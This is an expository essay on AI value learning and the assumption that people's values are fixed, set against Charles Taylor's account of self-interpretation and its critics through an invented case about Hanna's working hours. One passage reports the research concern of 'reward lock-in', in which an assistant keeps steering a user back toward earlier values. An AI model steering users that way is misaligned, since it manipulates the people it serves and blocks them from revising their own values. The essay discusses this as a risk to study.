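# Self-interpreting agents and the problem of freezing values in learned models

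## What it means for a machine to learn a person's values

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from evidence such as what they do, what they write, and which of two answers they pick. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people would want them to. The alternative to value learning is for a programmer to write the goal down. This works for a goal like "keep the room at 20 degrees", but nobody knows how to do it for most of what people care about, and no one has managed it for "be a good assistant to this person".

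Most value-learning methods assume that what a person wants is a quantity that exists before measurement begins and stays the same throughout. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the mathematics. Some philosophers, and a growing number of AI researchers, doubt that people's wants work this way.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee, or finishing the accounts tonight over going home. Decision theorists represent these rankings with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies this. It shows that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then some utility function exists for which the person always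 prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers contain no information beyond the person's choices, and adding ten to all of them would leave every choice the same.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, traces part of this approach to control engineering, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same score. Lambert observes that human preferences, however, change with experience.

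Lambert also warns about the word "value", which means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. Value learning concerns something close to the second sense, what a person believes is important. A value model is any learned representation of what a person or group values, whether a reward function, a profile or a page of text.

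### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car joining a congested motorway. An engineer could write a reward for good merging by hand, but would need much trial and error to balance speed against the gaps in front and behind. Inverse reinforcement learning can instead infer the reward from existing recordings of human drivers.

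1. The engineer describes the setting: the situations that can arise, the actions open to the driver, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another.
2. The engineer supplies recordings of what drivers did in each situation.
3. The engineer assumes that the drivers were doing as well as possible according to some unknown reward function, often a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … . The features φ might be speed and distance, and the weights w stand for how much the driver cares about each.
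4. An algorithm searches for weights that make the recorded behaviour come out as the best available.

The method assumes that the person's values stay constant, because R does not depend on time. The same weights score every moment of every recording. One standard summary of the data averages the amount of each feature across all the recordings, which discards their order. Suppose a driver was pushy in January and, after a near miss, gentle in June. The method returns one set of weights for both months, and those weights may describe a moderately pushy driver, which matches the driver's behavior in neither month.

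Researchers can relax the assumption that a person's reward function is fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats rewards that vary over time, partly because preferences can change. This adds to a problem that inverse reinforcement learning already has. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and makes all behaviour equally good. Letting the reward change from moment to moment adds more candidates, so the 2025 paper uses further assumptions to choose among them, such as that the reward switches as few times as possible. The engineer therefore still has to assume some regularity in how the person changes.

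### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time. Their system ran three processes in parallel.

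1. The program acts, and training adjusts it towards whatever the current reward estimate scores highly.
2. A person watches two clips of the behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks which is better.
3. The answer joins all the earlier ones in a database, and an algorithm refits the reward model, a neural network, so that its scores predict the choices on record.

Developers of language models later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and says the method is now one of several components in the later stages of training.

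The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

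A single r is fitted to the whole database. Suppose one person prefers A to B ten times in spring and B to A ten times in autumn. Those twenty choices are most probable if A and B have equal scores, so the fitted model represents the person as indifferent between them, which the person never was. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random, but a change of mind looks the same in the data as a run of mistakes. They also collected new comparisons throughout and chose training algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, but they expected the changes to come from updates to their estimate rather than from changes in the person's preferences.

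In practice, the comparisons often come from many paid labellers, so the "person" is a composite. Lambert mentions that labellers' preferences can also shift within a single sitting as they work through many examples, while the standard model treats each judgement as independent of the last.

### How common the assumption is

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with one static reward function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) describe a broader view, which they call the preferentist approach. On this view, preferences adequately represent human values, being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and developers should align AI systems with the preferences of one or more people.

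*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on value alignment. The group, which includes researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, started with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two members of the group read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as changing.

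| What Smart and colleagues looked for | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Uses principles as the basis of values | 9% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Treats values as static | 53% |

The last row bears most directly on the assumption, but it is the weakest. The two readers of a paper agreed on static versus dynamic only 51% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. The coding rule also counted a paper as static if it left change unexplained, so papers that didn't address change were grouped with papers that took values to be fixed. Agreement was much better on preferences as a stand-in (about 86%) and on utility maximisation (84%). Those two results have a different problem. All four starting papers concern training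 on human feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to use the same tools. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising for this reason.

The methods are better evidence than the 53%, because researchers who fit one reward function to a pool of comparisons treat their subjects as constant, whether or not they say so. They may still know that people change. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from a separate search and also found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing, but "value dynamism" was a recurring topic. So for many who use it, the static reward function is a simplification rather than a belief about people, and some defend it as sound.

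### Hanna's working hours

An invented case shows what the simplification leaves out. In March, Hanna tells her AI assistant to protect her long working hours because she is ambitious. The assistant fills her evenings with work and turns down anything that would take her home early. In June, after a long talk with a friend, she describes the same hours as a way of avoiding home. What she wants changes too. She asks for two evenings a week at home and is no longer sure about the promotion.

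Hanna's behaviour before June doesn't show which description was right. Suppose she has five free hours in an evening and spends h of them at the office and the rest at home. An ambitious Hanna might get one point for each hour at the office, for a total of h. An avoidant Hanna might lose one point for each hour at home, for a total of −(5 − h), or h − 5. The totals always differ by five, so they rank every possible evening in the same order. Neither inverse reinforcement learning applied to any number of such evenings nor a reward model fitted to her choices between schedules could distinguish the two. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) makes the general point that different values can lead to the same behaviour.

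Seeing where Hanna goes on a night when the office is closed would help show whether she stays at work out of ambition or to avoid home. She would have a reason to choose the cinema over home only if she were avoiding home. The assistant might have watched for that. It could also have asked her, but in March she would have sincerely answered "ambition".

### Four things "freezing" can mean

Critics of value learning sometimes say that it freezes people's values. The complaint can mean four things, and they call for different remedies.

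A record of someone's values can go out of date. In June, the assistant still has its note from March, "protect evening work, she is ambitious", though it no longer fits. The note can be corrected, just like an old entry in an address book.

A training objective can treat changing values as constant. Carroll and colleagues describe one in which a developer learns a person's initial reward function, R₀, and then trains the system to maximise the sum of R₀ over every later step. Under that objective, what happens in June is scored by the standards Hanna held in March. Correcting the note would not help unless the developer also changed what the system maximises.

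A system can also pull a person back towards its record of their values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers fit it to the current preferences of Charlie, a user who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would eventually have questioned them. They warn of "reward lock-in". More generally, lock-in occurs when a system keeps a person or a society at earlier values that they would otherwise have revised. Hanna's assistant would be doing this if it brought up the promotion whenever she hesitated over an evening's work, and so kept the June conversation from changing her values. To establish that this happened, we would have to compare how her values develop with the assistant to how they would have developed without it, which we cannot learn from reading the code.

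Finally, a format can lack any place to record that a person has reinterpreted her own motives. Suppose the assistant represents Hanna as a set of weights on pay, promotion, sleep and hours worked. Even if it refits the weights every night, it cannot record what she came to think in June, that what she used to call ambition was avoiding home. The format has no weight for avoiding home and no field for her change of mind. A plain-text profile could record both, though a developer would still have to make the system act on them.

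### What happened in June

On one reading of Hanna's case, the usual methods only need more data. She had been avoiding home all along, the friend helped her see it, and an assistant with more varied evidence might have inferred it sooner. On another reading, the conversation changed her, as a move or an illness might have, and the assistant needs to update its model of her.

A third reading draws on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that human beings are self-interpreting creatures, to use a phrase from Ruth Abbey's introduction to *Charles Taylor*. In his view, a person's understanding of what she feels, wants and cares about partly makes those things what they are. Seeing herself more clearly therefore also changes her or, as Taylor puts it in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, "changes the object known".

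If Taylor is right, the question of why Hanna worked late may have had no complete answer in March for a better method to find. If a machine learns people's values as though such answers already existed, does it misdescribe those people, and does it harm them?

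## Taylor's argument that putting a value into words changes it

Charles Taylor developed this view in essays of the 1970s and 1980s and returned to it in *The Language Animal* (2016). In *Self-interpreting animals*, which appeared in his 1985 collection *Human Agency and Language*, he notes that the idea of human beings as self-interpreting was already familiar from Wilhelm Dilthey, Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. He thought it could still be unclear what the idea means and how anyone could show that it is true. He planned to build it up in stages, with later claims resting on earlier ones. The easiest place to begin is with how people judge their own desires.

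### Weak and strong evaluation

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette and also wish the craving would go away. Frankfurt called such a wish a second-order desire and thought that the capacity to form them distinguishes humans from other animals. Taylor takes up the idea in *What is human agency?*, the 1985 revision of his 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self", and adds that people judge their desires in two different ways.

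In weak evaluation, a person asks only which desire is stronger, or how to satisfy both. Taylor's example is someone who is hungry but puts off lunch so that there is time to swim as well. Nothing is wrong with either desire, and the conflict would disappear if the pool stayed open longer. In strong evaluation, a person judges a desire as worthy or unworthy, brave or cowardly, deep or shallow. A change of schedule would not resolve the conflict of a soldier who wants to run away and despises himself for it. "Cowardly" takes its meaning from the contrast with "brave", so someone who sees standing firm as brave already sees running away as bad.

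Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with desires that lapse. Someone who wanted vanilla ice cream yesterday and wants strawberry today is not bound by yesterday's preference, but someone who noticed one morning that they no longer cared whether people drowned would think something had gone wrong with them. People experience a strong evaluation as a standard that holds whether or not they want what it favours. The standard need not be moral, since Taylor also counts aesthetic judgements, and people apply such standards to emotions, motives and ways of life as well as to desires.

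Weak and strong evaluation can recommend the same action. Taylor imagines a person who eats too many rich desserts and is trying to stop. The person may reason that cake raises cholesterol and spoils other pleasures, so that on balance it isn't worth it, or may think it degrading to have so little control over an appetite. Both reasons favor eating less cake, so a record of choices between cake and fruit would look the same. But if someone invented a harmless cake, only the second reason would remain. Hanna's long hours were similar, because she would have ranked her options the same way every evening whether she was acting from ambition or avoidance.

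The soldier condemns his own fear even though it may be the strongest desire he has at that moment. A decision theorist might treat a strong evaluation as just a preference with a very large weight, which would capture how firmly people hold to some of their standards but not the soldier's judgement of his fear.

### Feelings that depend on what a situation means

Taylor next turns to emotions. A toothache can hurt without the sufferer believing anything in particular about it, but a person who is ashamed takes something about himself to be shameful. Taylor's example is a man ashamed of his shrill voice. Measuring the pitch of his voice cannot show that it is shameful. It can be shameful only for someone who cares how he comes across and lives among people for whom such a voice detracts from a man's dignity.

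In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor argues that we can't define shame without going in a circle. To explain shame, we have to mention the humiliating situations that call for it and the responses it prompts, such as hiding or covering up. But explaining what makes a situation humiliating requires mentioning shame, and hiding from shame differs from hiding from the rain only because of what the person feels. Blushing can't identify shame on its own, since people also blush from embarrassment, anger and heat. We learn all these terms together, by growing up among people who use them.

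Taylor's argument concerns feelings that bear on what sort of person one is or ought to be, such as shame, remorse, pride and admiration. These feelings already involve strong evaluation, since to feel remorse is to hold oneself to a standard. He does not extend the argument to hunger or physical pain, which don't depend on self-interpretation, or to the kind of fear an animal can have of a predator without any view of itself.

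### How a better description changes the feeling

If shame consists partly in seeing a situation as humiliating, then a person who stops seeing it that way will no longer feel quite the same thing. Taylor gives the example of someone who feels guilty about a practice and later concludes that it was never wrong. The guilt may vanish. If it lingers, it feels different, because the person now experiences it as a leftover from childhood and no longer believes they did wrong.

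Taylor's 2024 book *Cosmic Connections* gives a more complicated case, in a passage reproduced in Carrigan's (2024) *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*. A man is angry at what someone else has done and thinks of his anger as moral indignation. Then he sees that he was bothered by how bad the other person's action made his own inaction look. Taylor observes that the man's feelings then rearrange themselves, or come into conflict where there was none before. We can imagine that he wanted an apology while he thought he was indignant, but now may wish he had acted himself and may be the one who owes an apology.

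Such changes ordinarily come about through articulation, which means putting into words a sense of what matters that was vague before. In *The Language Animal*, Taylor connects this with a theory of language. He traces one tradition to Hobbes, Locke and Condillac, which treats words mainly as labels for things that people could notice without them. Taylor sides with the German Romantics Hamann, Herder and Humboldt, who thought that language also makes new things possible, including feelings, aims and relationships that creatures without language could not have. A reviewer of the book summarises the contrast as one between "accessive" disclosure, which is descriptive, and "existential" disclosure. Taylor also counts tone of voice, gesture and works of art as expression. Hanna might first notice the avoidance in how she tells her friend "I have to stay late", before she has any words for it.

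### What an articulation has to get right

Taylor holds that an articulation has to be faithful to the person's unclear sense of what is important, so people cannot make their feelings into whatever they like. But unlike the chairs in a room, which stay as they were after someone counts them, a vague sense of importance becomes more definite, and sometimes different, once the person formulates it.

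The same thing can be both shaped by a description and a test of it, as anyone who has hunted for a word knows. The writer rejects one candidate after another without yet having the right one to compare them with, and finding the right one makes the thought sharper. Articulations of value can go wrong in similar ways, as when people settle for a cliché, borrow a vocabulary that doesn't fit their lives, or choose the description that flatters them. If Hanna announced that she worked late out of laziness, saying so would not make it true, and the feelings it was supposed to explain would not change.

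Taylor is firmest about this when he argues against Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre described a young man in wartime who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight, and concluded that only the choice itself could settle what he ought to do. Taylor replies that the young man is in agony because he already feels both claims. If choosing created them, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. Middelkoop, in a paper on this dispute, writes that a radical choice of the sort Sartre describes depends on a more basic strong evaluation that Sartre's theory overlooks.

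Taylor therefore does not hold that values are whatever a person says they are. Meijer recounts that in 1994 Taylor wrote that he should find another term for "evaluation", because the word suggests that people confer value by evaluating. In a 2011 essay he went further and held that people who make strong evaluations claim to track some reality and can be criticized for getting it wrong. Meijer thinks Taylor has done more to raise than to answer the question of what kind of reality this could be, given that physics describes the universe without mentioning worth.

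### Reasoning by transitions

Taylor argues that even without a neutral way to measure worth, people can show that a new articulation improves on the old one, because practical reasoning is comparative. They can rarely prove a view correct from scratch, but they can show that moving from view A to view B is an improvement because the move resolves a contradiction or confusion in A, or takes account of something A ignored.

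Taylor illustrates this with a man, Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne. Joe sometimes resents her and has been assuming, without quite noticing, that people can't resent someone they love. He then realises that the two are compatible and becomes confident that he does love her. He trusts his present view over his former one because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, not by comparing his feelings with a definition of love. Someone who went from confidence to doubt by picking up the false assumption would have no such reason to trust the later view.

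The same reasoning could apply to Hanna. Suppose her friend pointed out that she stayed late in quiet weeks as well as busy ones. Avoidance would explain the quiet weeks, which ambition would not, and it would also explain why ambition had seemed such a convenient answer in March. By her own standards, Hanna would then understand herself better, though her understanding might still be incomplete and another conversation in September could improve it. But if she dropped the word "ambition" because she was exhausted and her friend kept pressing, there would be much less reason to accept the same words in June.

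Meijer points out that Taylor calls such arguments *ad hominem*, meaning that they start from what a particular person already accepts and can't honestly give up, not that they attack the person. Their obvious weakness is that a convert to almost anything can give an account of past confusion and present clarity. Taylor can reply that others may dispute such an account by offering a rival explanation of the change, such as loneliness or pressure. But feeling that one has cleared something up doesn't prove that one has, and telling the difference takes evidence about how the change came about, which a value model discards if it stores only Hanna's latest answer.

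### Three claims within the argument

Taylor presents all this as one view. Dividing it into three claims helps in applying it to machines that infer values, because each claim would require something different of such a machine. Neither Taylor nor his commentators make this division.

The causal claim is that putting a value into words tends to change it. If only this claim is true, Hanna could have had a definite motive in March that changed because she talked about it, just as a holiday might have changed it. Her assistant would have a real target at every moment, but asking about her values could change them. Her answer to a second question might depend on the first, so a method that pools her answers and discards their order would lose important information. Engineers know how to approach such problems, for example by recording when and how the assistant asked, or by comparing users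 it questioned with users it left alone. Psychological experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are.

The deeper, constitutive claim is that there is no fully determinate value to discover before articulation, because the interpretation is part of what makes the value what it is. Consider an assistant that expresses its uncertainty as probabilities and updates them on evidence. In March it might put 50% on "Hanna is ambitious" and 50% on "Hanna is avoiding home". This implies that one description is true, that the assistant doesn't know which, and that with enough evidence it should approach certainty. If the constitutive claim is right, there may be nothing for it to become certain about. Hanna enjoyed praise and dreaded the journey home, but she had not interpreted either feeling in a definite way. It was settled that she wasn't staying for the free dinners, but not which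 of the two descriptions was true. The assistant would therefore be mistaken whether it moved to 99% on either description or stayed at 50%. It would need a way to represent "not settled", and it would have to recognise that asking Hanna might help to settle the matter.

The new-distinctions claim is that putting a value into words can introduce terms of evaluation that no earlier ranking of options contained. Suppose the assistant scores an evening by a function R(h) of the hours h that Hanna spends at the office. On Monday she stays five hours to finish a proposal she is proud of, and on Thursday she stays five hours answering messages that could have waited. Both evenings score R(5), so no choice of R can rank Monday above Thursday, as Hanna does after June. More observations will not help until the designer adds a variable for whether an evening is an escape, and the variable's value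 on a given night depends partly on how Hanna understands that night. A designer could reply that a rich enough format would have included the variable from the beginning, but the designer would then have to anticipate distinctions that users have not yet drawn.

One claim can be true without the other. For example, a person with wholly definite motives might still learn a new distinction from a novel. We can't decide between the causal and constitutive claims by watching people change after they talk about their values, because we would expect Hanna to be different afterwards under either one.

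### Moran on describing and deciding

Richard Moran, an American philosopher who has written on self-knowledge, accepts that Taylor has noticed something real but thinks the usual way of stating it makes it look like magic, as if people could come to feel something just by thinking that they feel it. People who try to be honest about their feelings assume they could be wrong about them, which would be impossible if every self-interpretation made itself true.

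Moran grants that someone who recognises only "feeling good" and "feeling not so good" will lack many of the emotions of a person with Henry James's vocabulary, and that someone who sees no difference between shame and embarrassment is a poor candidate for either. By contrast, a patient can have a heart murmur or heartburn without being able to tell them apart. This supports the new-distinctions claim but not the constitutive claim, because a person with a large emotional vocabulary can still misdescribe herself, and her mood may stay the same while her descriptions of it change.

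Moran thinks only a special group of self-interpretations make themselves true. Anyone who sincerely takes herself to be in two minds is in two minds, at least to some degree, because being wholehearted means having no such doubts. But people can sincerely believe they are wholehearted and be wrong, as many have been. So when Hanna says in June that she is no longer sure about the promotion, her sincerity does much to make it true, though it didn't do the same in March when she said just as sincerely, "I'm ambitious."

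Moran explains most other cases by an ambiguity in words like "interpret" and "describe". One can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, as an exercise, without changing one's mind about who painted it. Describing one's guilt as irrational in the same way doesn't change the guilt unless one comes to believe that it is irrational, and people can't believe things at will. The role of belief makes the change much less mysterious, because emotions like fear depend on beliefs. Someone who concludes that there is no danger will normally stop being afraid. The new belief doesn't alter what the earlier guilt was, but another feeling, perhaps relief mixed with embarrassment, has replaced it.

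Moran then distinguishes two meanings of "I don't know what I want." The speaker may be unaware of a desire she already has, which she might discover from her own behaviour, as a stranger could. Or she may be undecided, in which case the desire itself is unsettled and she makes up her mind by thinking about what is worth wanting. Moran calls this deliberative reflection, and he believes it explains why a person's own interpretation can shape her feelings when an onlooker's can't.

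Taylor can accept much of this. He had already denied that people can change their emotions at will by renaming them, so he can readily agree that only sincere interpretations count. Moran's point about the past is harder for him to accept. In Taylor's own recent example, the angry man discovers what had disturbed him, which sounds like a fact about the original anger. Taylor could answer that "replacement" misses the continuity in such cases. In June, Hanna may recognise something she had half felt for months, and she need not experience this as making a decision or swapping one motive for another.

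Moran also concedes, in Taylor's favor, that how people see their own feelings is part of their overall state, even when they see them wrongly. If two people are grateful to the same benefactor but one believes that all gratitude hides resentment, they will think and act differently in their gratitude. An account that left out this belief would be misleading whether or not the belief is true. A narrower constitutive claim therefore survives. Hanna's view of her hours in March was part of her motive at the time, and where she had not made up her mind, there was no settled desire to find. But the interpretation made in June did not retroactively determine what her motive in March had been. The assistant therefore can't treat every "I don't know" as missing data. If Hanna doesn't know her motives, more evidence may reveal them, but if she is undecided, evidence can only inform a decision that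 she has to make.

### Whether Taylor makes people too articulate

In the 1985 version of his essay, Taylor credited the strong evaluator with an articulacy and depth that someone who only weighs desires lacks. The American philosopher Owen Flanagan and others objected that this turns a habit of reflective people into a requirement for being a person at all. Flanagan adds that normal people act on simple urges, such as scratching an itch, and that even keen moralists plan their holidays by comparing conveniences. He also worries that the category is too broad. If judging things "better" or "worse" is enough, then a snob convinced of the superiority of her fashion sense is a strong evaluator.

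Meijer collects several replies to Flanagan. Ruth Abbey points out that Taylor never took every choice to involve strong evaluation, so the holiday plans are no counterexample. Nicholas Smith observes that Flanagan reads strong evaluation as narrowly ethical when Taylor meant something wider. Meijer accepts that the snob may count as a strong evaluator, but denies that just any evaluation can count as strong. Strong evaluation, he argues, concerns goods that people see as higher and as worth desiring even when they don't desire them. He also thinks Flanagan mistakes a background that people grow up in for an ability they may or may not exercise.

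Taylor conceded in 1994 that people can act from a strong evaluation without having articulated it or reflected on it critically. A farmer who would never sell to a developer, and can't say why, has a strong evaluation about the land. This answers Flanagan, but it limits the constitutive claim. If unspoken values can guide someone steadily for forty years, they are fairly definite without words, so the claim can't be that a value has no content until somebody formulates it. The claim is more plausible for people in Hanna's position, who have conflicting feelings, than for the farmer. Conduct can therefore be good evidence of what some people value, and a system that presses everyone for explanations could get a less accurate picture of the farmer's values than it would by watching what the farmer does.

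### Laitinen's reconstruction

The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen has most systematically sorted out how Taylor's claims depend on one another. In his 2003 dissertation, he examines three of them: that human beings cannot avoid strong evaluation, that realism about values makes the best sense of it, and that this realism must ultimately rest on what Taylor calls moral sources. He defends the first two with qualifications and rejects the third as superfluous or harmful. He also includes "small values", which Taylor tends to overlook because he emphasizes the higher and the noble.

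The argument that strong evaluation is inescapable is a transcendental argument, which starts from something people undeniably have and works out what must be true for them to have it. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, suggests that this label makes a simple point sound heavier than it is. The point is that much of what is peculiar to human life would be impossible without strong evaluation, and that a person who could strongly evaluate but had lost every standard for doing so would be in a frightening crisis. Taylor calls this an identity crisis, which Laitinen thinks may be misleading because people use that phrase for several conditions Taylor didn't have in mind.

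Laitinen also limits what self-interpretation can change. People interpret themselves and are strong evaluators whatever they believe about the matter. Someone who sincerely claims to be only a bundle of preferences is still a strong evaluator, but has a mistaken theory. Self-interpretation has more influence over identity, meaning what a particular person stands for. In a chapter comparing Taylor with the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Laitinen writes that both see identity as a matter of self-definitions that people draw from their culture and use to find their way in life.

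What Hanna cares about is a separate question from what is worth caring about. In his dissertation, Laitinen argues that values depend on human beings and their cultures, but that this doesn't make each person or culture right about them. On this view, the talk with her friend changed what Hanna cares about and part of who she is, but it did not make evenings at home worthwhile. If they are worthwhile in June, they may well have been worthwhile in March, when she was avoiding them. A system might then aim at something more stable than Hanna's latest account of herself, provided that its designers could say what that is and how a machine would find it.

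## The case for keeping a fixed target

Several economists and AI researchers have suggested what that more stable thing might be. Their suggestions are versions of the fixed-target view, according to which a value model may treat a person's basic values as unchanging while it learns and acts on them. They can all accept that Hanna behaves differently in June, but they disagree about what stays the same: her basic tastes, some quantity the machine is still estimating, her preferences on a chosen date, or what she would want after thinking everything through.

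### Stable tastes under changing conditions

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) takes its title from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker propose that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or skills, whereas people usually take the saying as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste.

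Stigler and Becker's method depends on separating what people buy from what they want. Households combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they care about, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Someone who hears a lot of good music, for example, tends to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this without the change in taste that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall proposed. In their account, listening builds a skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation than the last. Because appreciation then takes less time to produce, people consume more of it. Each dose of heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's capacity for euphoria. A user whose demand for euphoria barely falls as it becomes harder to produce will keep taking more of the drug even as it produces less euphoria.

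The same treatment works for Hanna's hours. Suppose she wants accomplishment and companionship and has five weekday evenings. An evening at the office produces one unit of accomplishment. An evening at home produces s units of companionship, where s depends on how well things go there. If she spends n evenings at home, her satisfaction is

U = √(5 − n) + √(s × n).

The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. In March, evenings at home end in arguments, and s is only 0.04. Five evenings at the office give Hanna √5, or about 2.24, while moving one of them home gives 2 + 0.2 = 2.20, so she stays at work. Suppose the talk with her friend taught her to head off the arguments, and s rises to two-thirds. Two evenings at home then give 2.89, against 2.82 for one and 2.83 for three. Hanna asks for two evenings at home, although U has not changed since March. An assistant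 that had learned U would have needed only the new value of s to reach the same choice.

This is a serious alternative to the idea that her values changed, and it makes testable predictions if somebody can measure s separately. If skill at home explains the change, Hanna should drift back to the office when her partner goes abroad for a month. She should also have little reason to feel ashamed of March, since she was doing the best she could with a low s. Stigler and Becker derive similar predictions, such as that a tax should reduce consumption a lot when the habit builds skill, as with music, but only slightly when it destroys capacity, as with heroin.

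But without a separate measure of s, the account fits any behavior. Whatever Hanna had done in June, an economist could have found some combination of skills and prices that made it optimal. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness in research. That standard is reasonable for explaining why a population smokes less after a tax, but it gives weaker support for what a machine should assume about one person. The preferences that the theory holds fixed are also very general. An assistant that knew Hanna wanted accomplishment and companionship would know almost nothing about her, because most of what is particular to her is what she counts as companionship and how she gets it, and the theory allows both to change.

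Some experiments seem to show people discovering what they want. *Preference Discovery* keeps the assumption that people have stable underlying preferences and adds that they learn them by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. It cites studies in which repeated choice reduced common errors, and one in which people converged on a "true induced value". The experimenter supplies an induced value, for example by promising to pay a set sum for each token a participant holds. Such experiments show that people can find a value the experimenter has set, but they can't show that there was anything to find about Hanna's motives in March, which is what the constitutive claim denies.

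The theory has more trouble with strong evaluation. In June Hanna thinks her March evenings were evasive, and an economist might explain this by adding "honesty with oneself" to the list of commodities. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, similarly models virtue as human capital, a tool for getting other things rather than a taste. On this approach, a brave soldier has a useful skill. But the soldier in Taylor's example would despise himself for running away even if running served his other aims. And the economist could add the new commodity only after Hanna had drawn the distinction herself, so the explanation again comes after the event.

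### A learner that stays uncertain

Designers don't need to commit to a list of basic tastes if they can build a machine that remains uncertain about them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his approach to AI safety on this idea. In his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behaviour. Russell accepts that people can't necessarily articulate their values, and he takes this as a reason to build machines that respond to those values whatever they turn out to be.

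*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over possible values of θ, which it updates as it watches the human act.

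In their example, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by using her turn to teach the robot her preferences. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread her choice, because it assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them.

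This kind of machine has advantages over one that maximises a reward function it treats as known. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists several results about such games, now called assistance games. In the basic model, a robot that is uncertain what the human wants has no incentive to stop her switching it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she didn't want. It also tends to leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know. An assistant built this way would not have turned down Hanna's invitations all spring because of one remark about ambition.

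Yet what it is uncertain about does not change, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a static parameter that the human observes at the start. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the human is "a full information agent" to cut the computation by an exponential factor. The same shortcut lets them relax the assumption that she acts rationally. So in their model Hanna may act irrationally, but she always knows what she wants. Other researchers have studied humans who have to discover their own preferences, but those models also assume that a true set of preferences exists.

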